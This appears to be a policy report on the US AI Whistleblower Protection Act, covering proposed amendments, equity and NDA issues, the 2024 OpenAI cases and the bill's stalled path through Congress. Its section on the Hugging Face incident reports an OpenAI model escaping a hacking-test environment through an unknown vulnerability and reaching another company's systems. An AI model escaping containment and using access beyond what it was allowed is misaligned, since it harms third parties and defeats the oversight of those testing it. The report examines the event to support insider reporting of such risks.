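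One proposed change is to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond" from the danger clause. Its proponents write that federal whistleblower law has never used the phrase, whereas "substantial and specific danger" has three decades of case law behind it. They fear that a worker would have to show both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that an employer could defeat her claim by pointing to any response, even a cosmetic one.

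The reasonable-belief standard reduces this problem more than they acknowledge. The worker doesn't have to prove that the response was inadequate, only that she reasonably believed it was, and a cosmetic fix would support her belief. The phrase could do more harm to early warnings, leaving the most prompt and cooperative reports with the weakest protection. If an engineer finds on Monday that a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, and tells her manager that afternoon, the company has hardly had time to respond inadequately. If it fires her on Tuesday, its lawyers can argue that she never reported an AI violation.

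Deleting the phrase would fix that, but a company that had found a dangerous capability and contained it well could then no longer object if a worker took the details to Congress.

#### Agreements that deter reporting

Bullock and Arnold wrote that the bill's ban on waivers "clearly resolves the NDA issue". Gitau and colleagues disagree, and are more convincing on this point. The ban helps a worker who has already made a report, but not one who keeps quiet because she believes what her contract says. According to Sayidali and colleagues, a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog agency, found that sweeping NDAs deter reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced.

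SEC Rule 21F-17, which OpenAI's insiders invoked in 2024, makes a restrictive agreement itself a violation. The SEC brought a record number of cases under it in the 2024 fiscal year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. Gitau and colleagues propose copying the rule into the bill and forbidding any agreement that "could reasonably be understood" to restrict protected reports.

A rule against contracts that silence workers needs an agency to enforce it, because a worker who stays silent has suffered no retaliation to complain about. The SEC enforces its own rule, but the bill does not let the Labor Department fine anyone. A separate proposal would allow civil penalties of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million, compared with $10,000 under California's Labor Code. As drafted, the penalty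 applies only to the subsection that bans retaliation, so Congress would have to put the contract rule in that subsection for the penalty to cover it.

#### Equity

The bill provides double back pay but doesn't mention shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Even if a court counted only the cash, double back pay for one year would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000, close to the engineer's total pay for that year.

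The equity a whistleblower has already built up is the bigger worry, because it may be worth several years' salary. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably lets workers recover lost vested equity and count unvested equity in their damages. But there is little case law, and in *Shah v. Skillz* a California court held that stock options are not wages. Sayidali and colleagues add that employees of private AI companies often depend on sales the company controls to cash out their shares. They suggest adding a sentence to the bill that expressly defines clawing back equity as retaliation, which would resolve a large uncertainty.

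#### Outside testers, state law and going public

Grassley has dealt before with the problem of workers outside the company. He and Senator Patrick Leahy wrote the whistleblower provision in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and they later protested that the Labor Department read it too narrowly. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases had failed, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary. Congress widened the law in 2010, and the Supreme Court later confirmed, in *Lawson v. FMR LLC*, that it also covered contractors' employees. Gitau and colleagues want the AI bill to cover anyone a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Under that wording, an academic who tests a public chatbot on her own would probably still have no protection.

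They would also protect reports that a company has broken a state AI law. Employees in California already have this protection under state law, so the change would matter most to contractors and to people who work in states with weaker laws.

Their most ambitious proposal concerns public disclosure. A worker could go public if an earlier report had brought no adequate action within a reasonable time, or if she reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious. She could also do so if she reasonably believed that official channels would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. Classified information would stay excluded. The proposal is close to the fourth commitment in the Right to Warn letter, and Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that direct public disclosure would be new to American law. The retaliation condition might cover a large share of leaks,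 since many AI workers could reasonably expect retaliation after the events of 2024.

#### Visas and injunctions

Many AI workers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so they may have to leave the country before a reinstatement order is issued. Gitau and colleagues propose giving them work authorisation and protection from removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending.

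Their request for injunctions is less pressing. They say the bill offers relief only after a worker wins, but OSHA's preliminary order can already return her to her job before any hearing. An injunction would mainly add a court's authority.

### A disputed dismissal in January 2026

Gitau and colleagues also want to borrow a rule from California's SB 497. If an employer punished a worker within 90 days of a protected report, the law would presume retaliation unless the employer could rebut it. Sayidali and colleagues use a recent case at OpenAI to show how hard retaliation is to prove.

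In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy. According to Sayidali and colleagues, she had objected to a risky product launch and raised child-safety concerns in the preceding weeks. The product was an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI told her she was dismissed for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, and said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, and no public evidence establishes which account is true.

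If the bill had been in force, she would first have had to show that she made a protected disclosure. A warning to a supervisor about a particular risk to children might well qualify, but a general objection to sexual content probably would not. The timing could then have been enough to establish her initial case, even without a presumption, and OpenAI would have had to rebut it with "clear and convincing" evidence.

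With the presumption, she would not have had to prove at a hearing that her objections contributed to the decision. The case would still have depended on when OpenAI learned of the discrimination allegation, what evidence it had, and how it had treated others accused of similar conduct. A presumption would probably make more difference where an employer gives a vague reason, such as a reorganisation or a poor fit.

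### The 2024 cases under the bill

The bill would have helped Leopold Aschenbrenner more than any other OpenAI insider who complained in 2024. His memo warned that foreign actors could steal OpenAI's models or research secrets, and the bill's definition of an AI security vulnerability covers the theft of a state-of-the-art model. That definition has no "appropriately respond" clause, so OpenAI's response to the memo would not have mattered.

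Aschenbrenner would have had a serious but uncertain claim under the bill. The board members who received the memo might not count as "working for the employer". But he told Dwarkesh Patel that he had first shared it with colleagues and a couple of OpenAI's leaders, and the bill would protect a report to any leader he reasonably believed could act on it. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the company's formal warning was for the later report to the board. If a tribunal believed his account of the dismissal, it would still probably find that the memo was a contributing factor. OpenAI, which disputes that account, would have had to prove that it would have fired him anyway, perhaps for sharing a document with outside researchers, which the bill does not protect.

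The bill would also have covered William Saunders when he testified to the Senate, because it protects former employees and lists congressional committees among the permitted recipients. His claim that engineers could have stolen GPT-4 would count even though the lapse was in the past, because the test is whether the model was state-of-the-art at the time. His broader complaint that OpenAI put deployment ahead of rigour is less likely to qualify, since it doesn't identify a specific danger. He may have had no grounds to sue, however, because he had already resigned and there is no public evidence that OpenAI punished him for testifying. If it had cancelled his equity in response, he could have sued, and the main issue would have been the uncertainty over equity.

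The bill would not have covered Daniel Kokotajlo's case, which did the most to draw attention to OpenAI's contracts. OpenAI threatened his equity because he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. The bill forbids punishing someone for giving information to an official or a suitable person inside the company, and refusing to sign a contract does not disclose information. The bill also would not have protected his April 2024 public statement on the online forum LessWrong, which AIWI includes in its timeline of the case.

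He might have had a claim if he had warned a supervisor about a specific danger and OpenAI had threatened his equity because of that warning. But the threat was in the company's standard exit papers, which suggests that OpenAI would have made it regardless of what he had reported. Of the July 2026 proposals, only the one modelled on Rule 21F-17 clearly addresses his situation, because it would have barred OpenAI from imposing an agreement that employees could reasonably read as forbidding them to talk to regulators.

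## The bill's path through Congress to December 2026

In its first year, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act gained one Senate sponsor and made no progress in committee. Its supporters then tried to put the same protections into larger bills. Those bills' chances of passing depended mostly on other disputes, including whether Congress should override state AI laws and whether it should fund a war in Iran.

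### Sponsors and committee

Grassley introduced S. 1792 with five cosponsors, according to the U.S. Senate text: Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz, and Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 also lists Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who joined later, which brings the total to four Democratic and three Republican sponsors. The trade news site MeriTalk reported at the time that Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu would lead the House companion, H.R. 3460. Both represent California, the state with the best-known AI whistleblower law.

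The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. The bill concerns AI security, but its official purpose is to "prohibit employment discrimination against whistleblowers", which makes it a labour bill. The referral didn't help Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee and has no seat on the labour committee. The labour committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, largely decides which bills get a hearing or a markup (the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it).

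According to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026), a tracking page updated in June 2026, Hawley was the only one of the committee's 23 members to have cosponsored the bill. The referral of 15 May 2025 was still the only official action, so there had been no hearing, markup or vote, and no senator had spoken about the bill on the floor. By the page's count, the bill had gone 258 days without a new cosponsor.

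Most bills die this way, and the delay doesn't prove that anyone was working against this one, which had drawn little public opposition. LegisLetter lists eight lobbying filings on the bill, all from BSA The Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies. The filings show that at least part of the industry was paying attention to the bill, but not necessarily whether BSA supported or opposed it.

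### How preemption became part of the argument

In the summer of 2025, Republicans tried to use a large tax bill to stop states from regulating AI, a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Semafor reported that Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it, so all seven Senate sponsors of the whistleblower bill voted to remove it.

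President Trump revived the idea in November, complaining of "overregulation by the States". Its supporters wanted to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026. Congress passes a defence policy bill every year, so legislators often attach measures that would struggle to pass alone. The Office of Senator Markey (2025) called this an attempt to "sneak" in a last-minute provision in a letter of 20 November, and urged Senate Democrats to unite against the defence bill. One person familiar with the negotiations told Semafor that preemption was a "red line" for Democrats.

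Some Republicans also objected to the block on state AI laws. On 2 December 2025, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told reporters that its supporters were "looking at other places" to pass it, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (Belanger, 2025).

The whistleblower coalition's letter supporting the Grassley bill and opposing preemption has the same date, so it almost certainly came too late to affect that decision. But it shows the coalition's position on a bargain that was becoming plausible, in which Congress would suspend state AI laws and offer some federal protections in return. Whistleblower protection is an obvious one to offer, since it has support in both parties and doesn't require companies to test or license anything.

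A worker's view of that bargain might depend on where she lives. A risk assessor at OpenAI's San Francisco office who is covered by California's SB 53 has an anonymous reporting channel and a ban on restrictive contracts, both of which the Grassley bill lacks. If Congress passed the bill and left state law alone, she would have both sets of protections. If Congress also suspended SB 53, she could report a wider range of dangers but would lose the anonymous channel and the contract ban. A contractor in Texas would lose much less.

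### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte soon proposed such a bargain. On 4 June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would suspend some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft, called the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower protections in section 113.

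Obernolte and Trahan, who wrote the draft, had both taken an interest in AI workers before. Obernolte leads the House version of the Grassley bill, and Trahan joined Elizabeth Warren in August 2024 in questioning OpenAI about its treatment of staff. Their draft was milder than the 2025 ban, which Belanger described as lasting a decade, and it had a Democratic co-author. A safety group still told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

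Sayidali and colleagues compared the draft's whistleblower section with the Grassley bill and the Senate's proposed NDAA amendment in August 2026. They considered Grassley's bill the strongest of the three and praised the Great American AI Act only "to an extent". They described a good deal of common ground:

| | What they found in the three proposals |
|---|---|
| Who has protection | People whom the company pays. Unpaid academics and outside testers have none. |
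| What a worker must believe | Her belief that she is reporting misconduct must be reasonable, but she need not be right. |
| Where she may report | Inside the company and outside it. |
| Non-disclosure agreements | A company can't enforce one against her for a protected report, but may still ask her to sign it. |
| Forced arbitration | Barred, if the company imposed it before the dispute arose. |
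| Loss of equity | Unclear. A court would have to decide whether taking back shares counts as retaliation. |

Passing the draft instead of the Grassley bill would leave the main problem of 2024 unsolved. Neither text forbids restrictive agreements or clearly helps someone who risks losing shares by refusing to sign one, as Daniel Kokotajlo did.

There is still a reasonable case for accepting the package, since the Grassley bill had gone more than a year without a hearing. Companies that want relief from state laws have a reason to push for the Great American AI Act, while no powerful industry has much to gain from a whistleblower bill on its own. But preempting state laws also brings opponents, who could defeat the package even if few senators would oppose its whistleblower clause. The votes and negotiations of 2025 suggest that this risk was real. A shorter suspension of state laws might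 have changed some minds.

In their article on what they call "the current AI bills", Sayidali and colleagues don't discuss Lieu's separate, broader AI bill or the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a House bill from July 2026. The omission is weak evidence that neither had become an important route for whistleblower protection by August, but it doesn't establish what either bill contains.

### The amendment to the defence bill

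On 24 June 2026, Grassley and Coons tried to amend the annual defense bill, as preemption's supporters had the year before. The Congressional Record (2026) lists their amendment, SA 6115, to S. 4784, the Senate's NDAA for fiscal 2027. The entry doesn't give the amendment's subject, but its sponsors and date match the whistleblower amendment that Sayidali and colleagues describe.

According to the Congressional Record, the Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table". This means that a senator may call it up if the Senate debates the defence bill, not that the Senate rejected it. The same day's list includes more than 370 amendments to the bill, and most amendments in a list of that size never get their own vote. Many depend on the bill's managers, who can combine uncontroversial ones into a single package.

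Only two senators put their names to SA 6115. Blackburn, Klobuchar, Schatz and Slotkin, who had sponsored the original bill, all submitted other amendments that day but did not join this one. An amendment led by Tom Cotton had 21 names. The small number on SA 6115 may mean very little, because senators can add their names later and many amendments in the list have just one Republican and one Democrat. But it does suggest that the sponsors weren't running a large public campaign for the amendment.

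#### Does it add contractors?

Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment's protections "nearly identical" to those in the Grassley bill, S. 1792, but also write that the amendment "strengthens" the federal approach by extending protection to contractors and providing meaningful remedies. These statements don't fit together well, because S. 1792 already covers current and former independent contractors and offers reinstatement and double back pay.

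The amendment might cover another group, such as employees of a contracting firm who are sent to work at an AI company. But S. 1792 also covers them to some extent, since its definition of an employer includes contractors and subcontractors, as LegisLetter points out. More likely, the article contains a mistake. Either way, the coverage of contractors is not a reason to prefer the amendment to the bill.

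#### What happened to it

On 14 July Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill because they objected to the war in Iran and to the bill's cost. The motion to begin debate received 50 votes to 46, but needed 60 to pass. Without debate, Grassley could not call up his amendment.

On 22 July the House passed its own version, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that the House had arranged to attach the defence bill to the SAVE America Act, which would impose stricter voter identification rules. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that act, and Republican leaders in the Senate said they didn't have the votes to pass it. The employment provision therefore depended on a bill held up by disputes over a war and over voting rules.

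Five weeks after the Senate failed to open debate, Sayidali and colleagues wrote on 20 August that the amendment gave the proposal "its best chance of reaching a vote". They may still have been right, because the bill had so little chance in committee, but the amendment didn't have a good chance either.

As of 18 September, the House and Senate were about to start negotiating a final text, according to the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026). The Senate could still hold its own debate, but it might enter the talks with only the version that its Armed Services Committee had written in June. On 15 October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with that committee version, which indicates that the full Senate had not passed its own version.

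As of mid-October 2026, the Senate had probably neither adopted nor rejected SA 6115. The amendment was still awaiting debate. Negotiators could still have put its text into the final bill without a separate vote, as preemption's supporters had hoped to do with their measure late in 2025. There is no evidence that they did, but the outcome of the negotiations after mid-October is not established.

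### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model got out of the environment where the company was testing its hacking abilities. It exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Sayidali and colleagues used the incident to argue for the bill. They concluded that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and told a government body.

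The example is good because the danger was technical and fairly specific, and an insider might have noticed it before anyone outside could. It is also a harder test of the Grassley bill than their article suggests.

Suppose an engineer warned her manager that the test environment had a weak point that this model could find, but the manager ran the test anyway. If the engineer then wrote to a federal agency and OpenAI dismissed her, her strongest argument would be that OpenAI had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. OpenAI's lawyers might answer that a break-in at one private company is not a danger to public safety or national security. She could reply that many other developers rely on what Hugging Face hosts, so an intruder there could do damage well beyond Hugging Face itself. Her claim would be fairly strong because she would need only a reasonable belief.

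Her other possible arguments are weaker. The bill's definition of an AI security vulnerability covers lapses that let someone acquire advanced AI, and it is not clear that anyone has acquired a model that breaks into another company's systems. She could also argue that the intrusion broke federal hacking law, but that law generally requires intent, and OpenAI did not intend its model to leave the test.

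The bill also wouldn't protect her if she warned Hugging Face directly. Hugging Face is the company in danger and could act on the warning fastest, but it isn't on the list of permitted recipients because it is neither a regulator nor part of her employer.

The incident gave advocates a concrete case to cite, but it had no visible effect on the bill's progress. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) reported in September that lawmakers were becoming more willing to regulate AI, though the process might not be quick. Meanwhile, the defence bill was stuck over issues that the security failure at OpenAI did not affect.

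### The deadline of 3 January 2027

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. That applies to S. 1792, H.R. 3460, the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. An amendment lapses with the bill it would amend, so SA 6115 will lapse if S. 4784 does. On 5 December, supporters had just over four weeks left.

To pass the original bill in that time, the Senate would have to bypass or hurry a committee that had taken no recorded action on it by June, and the House would then have to pass the same text. The fastest route through the Senate needs unanimous consent, so a single senator can block it. Adding the protections to a final defence bill would be simpler, if the negotiators agreed and the defence bill itself could pass.

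Otherwise the sponsors must start again in the new Congress, with new bill numbers and a new list of cosponsors. No plan to reintroduce the bill is on record, but Grassley's term runs until January 2029, so he could do it himself. He could also change the text, for instance by adding the rule against restrictive contracts that advocates want. If he introduces the same text, the Senate will probably send it back to the same committee.
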